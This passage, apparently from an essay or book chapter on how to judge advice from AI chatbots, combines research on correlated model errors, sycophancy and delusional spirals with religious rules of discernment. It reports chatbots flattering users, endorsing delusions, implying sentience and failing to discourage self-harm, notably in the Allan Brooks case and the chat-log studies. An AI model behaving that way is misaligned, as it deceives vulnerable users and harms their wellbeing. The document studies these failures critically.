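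Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A user who consults the two best chatbots may therefore get two opinions that are less independent than the different brands suggest.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what a whole panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and judged whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli then estimated the number of independent votes that the panel's $k$ votes were worth:

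$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two models' errors, which was 0.39. Nine votes were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and the formula limits any number of similar models to about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, including Anthropic's Claude with Google's Gemini.

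Kohli estimated that groups of people did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. The comparison somewhat favours people because answers were judged against what most people had said, and some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Getting a second opinion from another company's model helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues paired up 15 open-weight models and read each model's judgement of true and false statements from its internal activity. The average correlation between errors was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But both models accepted a given false statement in 9.8% of cases when they were from the same family and 8.9% when they were from different families. With another way of reading the activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family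 (8.9% against 8.4%).

The formula shows why a more accurate second adviser can be more useful than a less correlated one. If two advisers are each right 80% of the time, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 raises the chance that they are right when they agree from 88% to only 89%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one of them with an adviser who is right 90% of the time raises it to 92%.

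A user can consult many models and still not get a right answer from any of them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8%.

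Unlike most personal advice, these tests have right answers. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) provides a little evidence from a task closer to ordinary counsel. Three models read tutoring conversations and diagnosed why each pupil had gone wrong in mathematics. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the experts' agreed view. If models can misread a pupil in the same way, they can probably do the same with Dana's brother.

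*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported that models from different companies give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) challenges the evidence for this. It re-examined the earlier paper's best-known example, in which models' metaphors about time were said to fall into two clusters, and found that they didn't. It also argues that much of the similarity is due to the shared request, since any two answers to the same question resemble each other more than answers to unrelated questions do. Some similarity remained after allowing for this, and the paper leaves open how much it matters. The evidence that models share errors on exam questions is much stronger than the evidence that they give everyone the same advice about life.

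The user can also cause two chatbots to agree. If Dana tells both how excited she is about the van, and both tend to please their users, both may approve. Ahab's prophets agreed for a similar reason, since they all knew what the king wanted to hear.

### Asking the same model again

Asking one model the same question repeatedly checks only whether its answers are consistent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed trials in which models answered each question 50 times, including difficult multiple-choice questions in science. In 77% of the trials with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these science questions, at least 80% of its answers matched, but the repeated answer was wrong in 48% of those trials. A smaller and less consistent OpenAI model was slightly more accurate. The exact rates will differ for newer models, but a model that has learned a mistake can repeat it as consistently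 as it repeats a correct answer.

The reversal test has the same limit. Even if a chatbot advises against the loan no matter which answer Dana hopes for, it may still be wrong about food vans.

### Allan Brooks and the question asked afresh

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman read the full transcript and reported the story in The New York Times that August. The conversation took about 300 hours over three weeks. ChatGPT told Brooks that his ideas about numbers amounted to a new mathematical framework. It later told him that the framework could break the encryption that protects the internet, and urged him to warn the authorities. Brooks had no training in mathematics and hadn't finished high school. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

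Brooks was asking the adviser whose judgement was in question. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that he and Eugene Torres both eventually suspected their chatbots of sycophancy but still sank further into their beliefs.

A second opinion helped. Brooks described the supposed discovery to Gemini, which he used at work, and asked how likely it was to be real. Gemini put the chance close to zero and explained that chatbots can produce convincing but false stories. Brooks took this back to ChatGPT, which finally admitted that the discovery wasn't real.

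The reporters then gave the existing conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and had each model write the next reply at several points in it. At each point, both responded much as ChatGPT had. So one Gemini model had rejected the discovery when Brooks described it outside that conversation, and another went along with it when continuing the conversation.

This was a journalists' test of one conversation with two models that their makers have since replaced, and the Gemini versions may not have been the same. It still suggests that the transcript mattered more than the brand of model. A long conversation that treats the discovery as settled, and includes weeks of praise and the user's excitement, gives a model asked to continue it many cues to respond in the same way. These models had read thousands of lines endorsing the discovery, whereas Vashitz's surgeons had read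 only one colleague's recommendation.

Gemini's correct answer to Brooks is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. Almost all amateur claims to have broken modern encryption are false, so a model that rejected every one without reading it would nearly always be right. Brooks only needed a reminder of the odds, but a person with an unusual but sound idea would need an adviser who looked at the details.

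The case is compatible with the advice to show a friend the whole conversation, because the two checks have different purposes. Ruth reads the transcript to look for pressure and for facts Dana left out. An adviser giving Dana a fresh judgement on the loan should see only the facts.

### What people do with two answers

A second answer can also lead people to reject a correct first one. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin ran three experiments in which people made decisions with an AI model's recommendation. When participants always saw a second opinion as well, whether from another person or another AI model, they followed fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones. When they could choose when to ask for another person's opinion, they sometimes followed fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones.

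The extra rejections were understandable false alarms. A doctor quoted in *Physicians' Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany* said that when two opinions differ, "the patient cannot judge who is right." People who have not thought about this in advance may side with the answer they prefer, or keep asking until someone gives it. Suppose the loan is unsound and each adviser has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. If Dana asks up to five independent advisers and stops at the first yes, she has a 67% chance of getting one.

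### A second opinion on the food van

Dana could seek a useful second opinion as follows.

1. She writes down the original facts, including the bank's refusal and the earlier loan that her brother never repaid. She leaves out the first chatbot's answer, its reasons and her own hopes.
2. She chooses an adviser who is likely to make different mistakes. An accountant who works with small caterers would be better than another chatbot, because the accountant has seen such businesses fail. If she can't find a suitable person, she uses another company's chatbot in a new conversation with memory turned off.
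3. Before she reads the reply, she writes down what she will do if it differs from the first. Her note might say, "If they disagree, I won't lend anything this month, and I'll ask to see his costs and bookings."
4. She asks for a verdict and the main reason for it, then compares the reasons as well as the verdicts.
5. Only then does she show each adviser the other's reasoning and ask what would settle the difference.

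It is easy to reveal the first answer by accident when asking for a second opinion. Asking "Another AI said this loan was too risky, do you agree?" reveals it, and so does pasting in the first AI's list of risks. Patients face the same choice about what to share with a second doctor. They should share the scans and blood results, which are facts, but the first doctor's conclusion can wait until the second has reached one. The advisers should then see each other's reasons, so that what the first one noticed isn't lost.

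The reasons matter because two advisers can agree by accident. If the chatbot opposes the loan because food vans often fail, and the accountant opposes it because half of Dana's savings is too much to risk on anything, she has two separate grounds for refusing. If both rely on the same figure for how often food vans close, she has only one ground, and she should check that figure.

Dana already has one opinion that is independent of any chatbot. The bank, which would have been risking its own money, refused her brother a loan. But the bank was judging whether it would be repaid with interest, while Dana might accept a loss to help him, so its refusal is relevant to only part of her question.

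The note in the third step should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Dana can lend the money next month but can't easily get it back, so waiting is safer when advisers disagree. If one adviser tells a man with chest pain to rest and another tells him to call an ambulance, he should call the ambulance. He shouldn't wait for a second opinion when delay is dangerous.

Disagreement can be a false alarm when the second adviser knows less. Dana may have told the first chatbot over several weeks that her brother has already signed up three festivals, and her shorter summary for the second might leave that out. The procedure can also miss bad counsel, because every adviser depends on the same account. If she forgets to mention that she may lose her job in the spring, the accountant and both chatbots could independently approve the loan for the same wrong reason. Someone who knows her,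 such as Ruth, is more likely to ask about the job.

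## Where the advice leads over time

An accountant or a second chatbot would judge Dana's loan as it stands on the day she asks, without knowing that three weeks earlier she had been considering something much smaller. Advice that goes wrong gradually can look reasonable at every step, so religious writers also examined an adviser's influence from the first suggestion to its results.

### Ignatius's rules for the second week

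The rule about the seducer's secret belongs to the first week of the *Spiritual Exercises*. For the second week, Ignatius of Loyola gives eight more rules, about deceptions that are harder to detect. He holds that a good angel and a bad one can both console a person, so feeling consoled doesn't show which angel is responsible. In the fourth rule, the bad angel starts by agreeing with a devout person, bringing "good and holy thoughts" of the kind the person already has, then little by little draws the person towards his own ends.

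Since the first thoughts are good, examining them reveals nothing. The fifth rule is therefore to examine the beginning, middle and end of a train of thought. If all three are good, the thoughts come from the good angel. They come from the bad one if they end in something wrong or distracting, take away the person's peace, or lead to something "less good than what the soul had previously proposed to do". That last comparison is useful for any kind of advice, because people can make it without a theory of good advice, as long as they know what they intended before the advice began.

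The sixth rule is for people who have already been deceived. Ignatius tells them to review their thoughts immediately and trace how each led down to the next, so that they recognise the pattern next time.

Loss of peace is a less reliable sign than the fifth rule suggests, and Ignatius explains why in the seventh. To people improving, the good angel's touch feels like a drop of water entering a sponge, and the bad angel's like a drop hitting stone. For people going from bad to worse, the feelings are reversed, and the bad angel comes in quietly, as if into his own home. Someone who has spent weeks on a false discovery may likewise find a chatbot's praise soothing and a friend's doubts upsetting.

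The eighth rule concerns the time after a powerful experience. Ignatius believes that some consolation comes directly from God and contains no deceit, but that the feeling lingers afterwards, and the person then forms plans and opinions that God didn't give. He wants people to examine these very carefully before believing them or acting on them. The rule therefore lets people trust the experience while doubting the plans that follow it. For example, a man may have a real insight about his career while talking to a chatbot at midnight and still be wrong to resign an hour later.

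A change of direction can also be a false alarm. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to win a promotion, and a month later she decides to quit because the chatbot has helped her work out that her company underpays her. The advice was good, even though it led her away from her original goal. Her case differs from a deception because she can name the fact that changed her mind.

### Fruits and failed predictions

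In Matthew 7, Jesus warns against false prophets who come in sheep's clothing and tells his listeners to know them by their fruits, or results. People can apply this test without understanding a prophet's teaching, but they have to wait for the results and can mistake which results count. A few verses later, Jesus says he will turn away people who prophesied and worked wonders in his name, so impressive feats aren't enough. Similarly, a chatbot's skill at mathematics is weak evidence about the quality of its marriage advice.

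Deuteronomy 18 has a narrower test. If a prophet speaks in God's name and the prediction doesn't come true, God didn't send the message, and nobody needs to fear the prophet. This works for definite predictions with a date, but badly for warnings. In the book of Jonah, the prophet announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, but God spares the city because the people listen and repent. If a chatbot warns Dana that the food van will fail without winter bookings, and her brother then finds some, she shouldn't count the van's survival against the chatbot.

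Forecasts given as probabilities are even harder to check. If the chatbot gives the van a 70% chance of lasting three years and the van closes after two, the forecast may still have been sound. Dana would need dozens of such forecasts to find out whether things the chatbot calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

Researchers can judge advice by its fruits across many people at once. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 adults in Britain. Some discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and 75% of them later said they had followed its advice. Compared with casual conversation, the advice had no significant long-term effect on well-being. That average could hide large benefits for some people and harm to others, and a single conversation may be too little to change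 anyone's well-being. Even so, people followed the advice more readily than its results justified.

### The monk who heard the truth for years

Cassian's Abbot Moses tells a story that counts against judging advice by its results. A monk in Mesopotamia had lived in his cell for many years with a discipline few in the region could match. For a long time the devil sent him only true visions, so that he would get used to believing them. Then the devil showed him the apostles and martyrs in darkness and filth, and the Jewish people dancing in brilliant light with Moses and the prophets. The monk concluded that he had to convert to Judaism to share their reward, and had himself circumcised. Cassian treats the conversion as the disaster, which reflects the Christian hostility to Judaism of his time, but the method of deception doesn't depend on that.

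Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, and the monk had a long one. A record is good evidence about an adviser who errs through ignorance, because ignorance usually shows up early, but it is poor evidence about one who gives accurate advice so that people will believe one later lie. Con artists use the same method when they repay several small loans before asking for a large one.

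A chatbot can produce the same result without a plan, because users tend to start with easy questions, as Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both did. Correct answers about office tasks may have made later answers about the nature of reality easier to believe, though they were no evidence that those later answers were true.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, even when all the questions are of one kind. If a chatbot errs on a share $p$ of such questions, independently each time, its chance of answering $n$ of them correctly in a row is $(1-p)^n$. With an error rate of 3%, it would answer all of 100 questions correctly about 5% of the time. A hundred correct answers therefore can't rule out a 3% error rate, which is too high for advice about mixing medicines.

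Deuteronomy 13 limits the value of a good record. Even if a prophet's sign comes true, the people must refuse him if he tells them to follow other gods. Cassian describes a monk who needed such a rule. A false angel had lit his cell every night without a lamp, and he took this as proof that its order to sacrifice his son was genuine. Users can likewise decide in advance what they won't do on an AI's advice, however good its record, such as stopping a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor.

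### Nineteen users who were harmed

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied cases where chatbot advice went badly wrong over months. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user grows more and more confident of a false belief that the chatbot keeps confirming. The researchers obtained the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group called the Human Line Project. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Of the messages where the model was known, 81% were with GPT-4o.

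Several of these histories began innocently, as Ignatius's fourth rule describes. One user asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with the chatbot, which was playing a recurring character. A third discussed physics, came to believe there was a way to see the future, and decided to notify space agencies. One user, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

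Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and drew up a list of 28 features to look for in users' or chatbots' messages. They couldn't read every message, so Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored each one from 0 to 10 for every relevant feature, with the three preceding messages as context. A feature counted as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some features. Three people then rated each of 560 messages without seeing Gemini's scores. Gemini agreed with the majority 78% of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms. The table gives the main results, with the share of Gemini's positive labels that the human raters confirmed.

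| Feature | Share of messages | Labels confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

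More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had at least one mark of sycophancy, according to the paper's text, though the figure given in its chart caption is more than 70%. The marks include restating and encouraging, which good counsellors also do, so either figure is easy to misread. The share of messages labelled for grand significance, 37.5%, is more alarming but less certain. Human raters confirmed only 4 of the 13 such labels they checked. If that rate held throughout, the true share would be closer to 12%, but thirteen messages are too few to settle this, and the raters often disagreed with one another about this feature.

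On average, conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages at the same relative point. They went on more than 50% longer after a message in which the chatbot implied that it was sentient. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may invite them. Users did often express romantic interest first. After a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient.

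The main limitation is that everyone in the sample had reported harm, and the researchers also left out logs with no evidence of delusions. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how common such spirals are, or to calculate a likelihood ratio for any of the 28 features, which would require knowing how often each appears in good counsel. If chatbots also affirm the user in 60% of their messages in harmless conversations, affirmation is almost useless as a warning. Claims of sentience are probably much rarer in ordinary chats about recipes and tax, which would make them a better sign, but the researchers didn't measure that.

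*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore et al., 2026) used logs from 19 such users to investigate how users and chatbots influenced each other. It fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over the following turns. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but this effect halved within about half a turn. The chatbot's own delusional messages affected it for longer, with a half-life of 2.5 turns. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, and raised the same odds for the user's next message by about 50%.

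These patterns in timing don't establish cause. Two people discussing ghosts will both keep mentioning ghosts, regardless of who believes in them, so some of the chatbot's apparent influence on its own later replies may come from the conversation staying on one subject. But the finding fits the journalists' test of the Brooks transcript, in which other companies' models continued the conversation much as ChatGPT had. It also suggests that a user who is being misled should leave the conversation rather than try to argue the chatbot out of its earlier replies.

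### What ordinary conversations look like

A broad sample of users gives less alarming results. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations where distortion was barely relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of distortion. The researchers worked from automated summaries to protect users' privacy. The frequencies in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the last column describes conversations graded moderate or severe.

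| Kind of distortion | What it looks like when severe | Severe cases | Usual course of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 1,300 | Escalates |
| Value judgement | The user hands moral verdicts over to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | Stays level |
| Action | The user hands many decisions over to Claude | 1 in 6,000 | Stays level |

Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and mild cases in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software.

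The grades measure only the potential for distortion, since a transcript rarely shows what a user went on to believe or do. The graders also found signs of actual distortion. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in about 1 in 5,600, the user appeared to have acted against their own values. These are probably underestimates, because most people don't go back to a chatbot to report how things turned out.

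In the reality cases, Claude most often validated what the user already suspected, with words such as "CONFIRMED". It rarely invented claims outright. In the action cases, it wrote complete messages for users to send to partners and relatives, sometimes telling them how many hours to wait first. Some users sent these messages and regretted it, writing "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". By contrast, most users who had acted on a false belief, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator, still held it.

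This is a serious problem for any test that judges advice by its results. Someone who sends a bad message sees the reply and can connect the harm to the advice. But a person who has come to believe that colleagues are spying on them will interpret lost friendships as further proof of the spying, not as harm caused by the advice.

Users' ratings follow the same pattern. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average where users had acted against their own values, but stayed above it where they had adopted false beliefs. The low ratings after regretted actions partly reflect the method, because the graders identified those cases by expressions of regret. People who rate conversations also aren't typical users. The high ratings from people who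 had adopted false beliefs are more informative, and are another reason not to treat satisfaction as a sign of good counsel.

Anthropic researchers led the study of their own company's product, but the results were unfavorable to it. A bigger concern is that the automated grading was held to a loose standard. More than 95% of the grades fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this counts a mild case graded as moderate as a success. The study also counts conversations rather than people. Users in Moore and colleagues' study had as many as 984 conversations each, so a small number of people may account for many of the severe cases.

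### A note written before the first message

Ignatius's rules call for a comparison with the person's earlier intentions, but people remember those badly once they have changed their minds. Users who want to apply this test therefore need to write their intentions down before they ask for advice. Dana could do it like this.

1. Before she asks the chatbot anything, she writes a dated note on paper: "Should I lend my brother £8,000 for a food van? I'm leaning towards no. I won't risk more than half my savings."
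2. After a week, or whenever she is about to act, she writes down what she now intends to do, without looking at the first note.
3. She compares the two notes. For each difference, she finds the point in the conversation where her intention changed and writes down what came just before it.
4. If she is elated or furious, she closes the app and does nothing irreversible until the feeling has passed.

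Suppose that after nine days her comparison looks like this.

| | First note | Ninth day | What came just before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to £8,000 | All £16,000 of her savings | Her brother signed contracts with three festivals |
| Her job | No change | Resign and run the van with him | The chatbot said she had a rare instinct for business |
| Ruth | Ask her first | Tell her afterwards | Nothing she can find |

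The festival contracts are real, and someone else could check whether they justify a bigger loan. The resignation rests on a compliment from a chatbot that has never seen her run anything. The change about Ruth has no reason behind it, and it removes the person most likely to object. The new plan is worse than the first in Ignatius's sense, though each step may have felt natural, because it puts her whole income at risk for one loan.

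The test can raise a false alarm when a plan changes for a good reason that the user can't identify, since people sometimes come to understand a problem gradually. It can also miss bad counsel, because a user who was already deluded on the first day will write a deluded note, and the later one will match it. It also won't catch much of what Sharma and colleagues call action distortion, which usually stayed level. A man who has asked a chatbot to write every text to his girlfriend since the first day will see no drift, but he could count how many of the messages he would have written himself.

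Waiting helps only if the user stops talking to the chatbot in the meantime. Brooks's conversation lasted three weeks, long enough for excitement to fade, but each new reply renewed it. Ignatius doesn't specify how long to wait, but Apollos asked the young monk for one day, and a night's sleep is a sensible minimum before sending a resignation letter. In the dice experiment on conflicts of interest, people resisted bad advice better when they had time to think. As with second opinions, waiting is a mistake when delay is dangerous.

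### Why results are slow evidence

People can judge advice by its results only after acting on it. By the time Dana knows how the van has done, her savings are gone or safe, and for the user who died, the evidence came too late to help. The written note helps because Dana can compare her intentions before acting on them.

Results also depend on luck. Suppose, with invented figures, that good advice turns out well 70% of the time and bad advice 50% of the time. One bad outcome is then only 1.7 times as likely after bad advice (50/30), and one good outcome is 0.7 times as likely (50/70). Likelihood ratios from independent outcomes multiply, so their logarithms add. If the advice is in fact bad, each outcome contributes on average

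$$0.5\ln\frac{50}{30}+0.5\ln\frac{50}{70}\approx 0.087$$

A combined ratio of 10 requires a total of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, or about 26 outcomes. Few people make 26 comparable decisions about lending money in a lifetime. Dana would learn more from why the van succeeded or failed than from the result alone. If it closes because of the winter trade that the chatbot told her to ignore, the advice was bad, but if it closes because a lorry hit it, she has learned nothing about the chatbot.

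A user who did collect 26 outcomes would probably have collected them from several models, and a newer model isn't always better. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts from 18 users' harmful conversations and had other models write the next reply at each of the user's turns. Behaviour such as endorsing delusions or claiming sentience appeared in 32% of the scored replies from GPT-4 Turbo, about 50% from its successor GPT-4o and 16% from the much later GPT-5.4. Someone who had come to trust GPT-4 Turbo would have carried that trust over to GPT-4o with no warning that it was worse.

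A good track record can fail to carry over even within the same model. When the researchers added another 350 messages from the original conversation before the excerpts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. So a user can't tell from many short, sensible conversations how a chatbot will behave weeks into a long one.

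## Whether people can use these tests on AI

Dana's notes and paired questions can protect her only if she uses them and acts on what she finds. She has to notice a sign of bad counsel, trust the chatbot less because of it, and then decide differently about the loan. Researchers have studied each of these three steps, and people who manage one often fail at the next.

### Noticing

Some users notice sycophancy without help. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on Reddit's ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. Users complained of stock praise such as "Perfect" and "Fantastic", and some invented their own tests. One proposed bad business ideas on purpose and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others pretended to be someone else, compared answers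 to differently worded questions, or tried the same prompt on Claude or Gemini. Ordinary users can evidently come up with versions of Plutarch's trick and the second opinion.

The forum can't show how common this is, because Noshin and colleagues searched for 73 words related to sycophancy, and people who have noticed nothing don't write posts about it. Experiments give a better idea, but their results depend on whether researchers ask participants to look for sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) used a questionnaire that asks people directly how sycophantic a chatbot was. Participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones. With a gap that large, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time.

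People did much worse when nobody had asked them to look. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, without being told whether the two differed. They rated both about equally helpful and reliable. One participant noticed that the less sycophantic chatbot warned of mistakes while the other "just validated my ideas", but thought this might be because of "the way I prompted". In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people couldn't tell a personalised chatbot from a standard one. Their average sycophancy ratings for the two were 4.4 and 4.6 on a nine-point scale, both slightly below the neutral midpoint.

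So people can recognise sycophancy when a question draws their attention to it, or when they have another answer to compare. Someone reading a single pleasant reply has neither. A reversal test gives them a second answer to compare, but only if they think to run one.

Noticing sycophancy doesn't always lower people's trust. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some people who noticed it became more sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it. One participant said the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Noshin and colleagues used word matching to estimate that about 10% of the Reddit discussions they studied expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and slightly fewer expressed serious concern. People coping with trauma or isolation often valued the validation. Some of them may have wanted comfort, and if so, they had no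 reason to distrust it.

People who notice flattery can also overcorrect. One Reddit user had been sure a project would succeed, then realised that the confidence came from ChatGPT's flattery and gave the project up. But the flattery was not evidence that the project was either good or bad.

### Trusting the chatbot less without changing one's mind

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests the second and third steps most directly. In the study, 2,610 people each discussed a real quarrel for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o. It was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, as in the earlier live chats by Cheng and colleagues. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only a banner above the conversation differed.

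One group saw no banner. A second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw that warning plus a statement that such behaviour had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. The table gives each group's difference from the group without a banner, in standard deviations.

| | AI label | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
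|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Seeing it as objective | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood by it | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
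| Willingness to repair the quarrel | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The two explicit warnings lowered trust by a small but statistically clear amount. None of the changes in the last two rows was statistically clear. People who read that the chatbot might agree with them when they were wrong were still about as convinced they were right, and about as unwilling to apologise, as people who read nothing.

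The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 and the feeling of being in the right by 0.08 or 0.09, but only the drop in trust was statistically significant. Before the study, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. The margins of error include drops in feeling right of up to 0.19 with one warning and 0.20 with the other, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit. The evidence against a benefit is stronger for repair, where the fullest warning could have helped by 0.09 at most.

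Even a drop of 0.20 standard deviations, the most these warnings could plausibly have achieved, would leave most of the problem. If such ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, that drop is about 0.3 points. The gap between the approving and disapproving chatbots in the earlier live chats was 1.04 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The warnings may have changed what people thought about the chatbot while its influence worked through feelings, since participants felt just as understood whichever banner they saw. People also tend to accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Someone who is sure they are right can read that a chatbot validates people who are wrong and conclude that the warning is for someone else. Finally, a warning may make users think they understand how the system works, which could make them rely on it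 more.

They cite two studies with similar results. Marvel and Ju (2026) tested warning labels as a form of inoculation, which means telling people about a method of influence beforehand so they can resist it. The labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short lesson in AI literacy didn't reduce over-reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. Over-reliance on wrong answers is a broader problem than sycophancy, so the second result suggests that general knowledge about AI may not be enough to prevent either.

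### Flattery that outlasts the discount

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta found a similar gap between judgement and influence long before chatbots. In their experiments, described by their university in Hong Kong (HKUST 2010), participants read a department store leaflet that praised their fashion sense. The store obviously wanted customers and had never met them. Participants who could take their time discounted the praise, but those who had five seconds for each answer rated the store and its sincerity much more favourably. Chan and Sengupta concluded that people keep their favourable first reaction to flattery even after they discount it.

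Participants then chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that hadn't flattered them. Of those who chose straight away, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. Their tendency to discount the flattery seems to have faded faster than the liking it produced.

This complicates the advice to sleep on a decision. Waiting lets excitement and anger subside, but after three days Dana may have forgotten why she distrusted the chatbot's praise and still feel that she has a talent for business. She can guard against this by writing down her objection before she waits, next to the intentions she recorded at the start. The experiment involved a coupon, though, which matters much less than a loan, and it measured goodwill towards the flatterer, not whether people took its advice.

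In a third experiment, participants who wrote about one of their own good qualities before reading the leaflet had a less favourable first reaction to it. People who already felt good about themselves may have had less need for a shop's compliments. This defence is more promising than a warning because it weakened the first reaction, which had persisted even when people discounted the compliments, but the experiment did not involve chatbots.

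### Warnings that did work

Warnings have worked well against a different kind of AI influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave an opinion on a political question, talked to a chatbot instructed to change it, then gave their opinion again. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that developers or others can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may then present information selectively.

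Without the warning, opinions moved about 8.4 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. The warning cut this movement by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37 to 60%. In the second experiment, telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion.

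These results are nearly the reverse of those for the sycophancy labels. Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced the chatbot's influence without significantly reducing trust in generative AI. The difference in trust may come partly from the questions, because Orchinik and Rand asked about AI in general, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the chatbot participants had just used.

The difference in influence probably has more to do with whether the chatbot disagreed or agreed with people. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots argued against most participants' existing opinions, so a warning gave people a reason to keep what they already believed. A sycophantic chatbot tells people they are already right. To resist it, they have to doubt themselves as well as the chatbot, and a warning banner gives them no particular reason to doubt themselves. If this is correct, warnings should protect Dana more from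 a chatbot that is trying to sell her a loan than from one that praises her plan.

Such warnings could also make people resist good advice, for example when a chatbot corrects a user's mistaken belief about a medicine. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether a warning weakens persuasion that benefits people, and they call for research on it.

### An ideal reasoner who knows about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues tested whether warnings fail because users are careless or vain by simulating a user with neither fault, who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She wants to know whether a claim is true, such as the claim that vaccines are safe, and at first considers it equally likely to be true or false. Each round of conversation has four steps.

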